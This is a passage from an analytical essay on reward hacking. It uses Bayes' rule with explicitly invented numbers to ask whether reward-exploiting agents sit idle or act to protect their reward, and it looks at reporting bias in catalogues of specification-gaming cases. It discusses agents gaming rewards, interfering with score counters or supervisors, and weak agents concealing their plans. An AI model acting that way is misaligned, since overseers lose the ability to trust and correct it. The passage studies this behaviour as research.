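### How much a loop should change anyone's mind

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a case should count. The new odds of one view against another equal the old odds times the probability of what happened under the first view, divided by its probability under the second. The table applies the rule to invented numbers, starting each time from even odds.

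| What the agent does | Probability under the idle view | Probability under the protection view | New probability of the idle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in a game with only a joystick | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| Stops in an open environment | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Carries on acting in an open environment | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.5% |
| Stops in an open environment, if weak agents hide their intentions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |

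Both views predict looping in the joystick game, because the agent can't do anything to its reward except collect it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so observing the loop, however many times, doesn't favor either view.

In an open environment, where an agent could interfere with its scoring or its supervisors, stopping raises the probability of the idle view to 75 percent, because stopping is three times as likely under that view as under the protection view (0.9 against 0.3). Carrying on is stronger evidence for the protection view, under which it is seven times as likely. The last row assumes that a weak agent would wait and conceal its plans, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests. In that case, stopping hardly favours either view.

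Even a small difference between the two views' predictions could matter if there were enough independent cases. If looping had a probability of 0.95 under the idle view and 0.90 under the alternative, one loop would raise the probability of the idle view from 50 to 51 percent, and ten independent loops would raise it to 63 percent. But the game cases are far from independent. Many come from the same Atari collection, and nearly all the agents lacked any way to interfere with the score counter.

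Turner's account adds a third possibility, that agents just repeat what training reinforced. It also predicts looping in the joystick game. If it gives stopping in an open environment a probability of 0.3, and all three accounts start out equally likely, then seeing an agent stop raises the probability of the idle view to 60 percent rather than 75. If training had reinforced stopping, Turner's account would predict stopping as strongly as the idle view does, and the idle view's probability would rise less.

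Most of the stops by language-model agents on real computers are equally uninformative, because submitting an answer usually ended the episode.

### Which cases become famous

The well-known cases are also a biased sample. Catalogues such as the one behind Krakovna and colleagues' article include only cases that people noticed and reported, so counting the entries that end in loops or stillness wouldn't show how common those endings are among exploits in general.

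A burning boat going in circles is funny, and anyone can see the problem in a few seconds of video. An agent that exploits a rounding error while otherwise playing normally is harder to spot and less fun to share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 exploits, of which 100 are loops, and that people report 30 percent of the loops but only 2 percent of the others. The catalogue would contain 30 loops and 18 other cases, so loops would make up about 63 percent of the entries but only 10 percent of the exploits.

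The bias may also hide cases that would help decide between the two views. If an agent stops moving early in training, its developers may suspect a software fault and restart it without recording it, which would make the idle view look weaker than it is. An agent that conceals an exploit to protect its reward is catalogued only if the concealment fails, so the protection view would also look weaker than it is.

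Striking stories also change as people retell them. Moynihan and Sandberg describe a rumour about a dolphin that "delighted himself to death" while stimulating its own brain. The dolphin more likely died because the experimenter had inserted the electrode with a hammer. Later accounts of the boat story also changed its details.

Studies that also report their ordinary runs are more useful. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, for example, published the low scores of their Q*bert agents. Without those scores, someone watching a video of the bug would think the agent could trigger it whenever it played.
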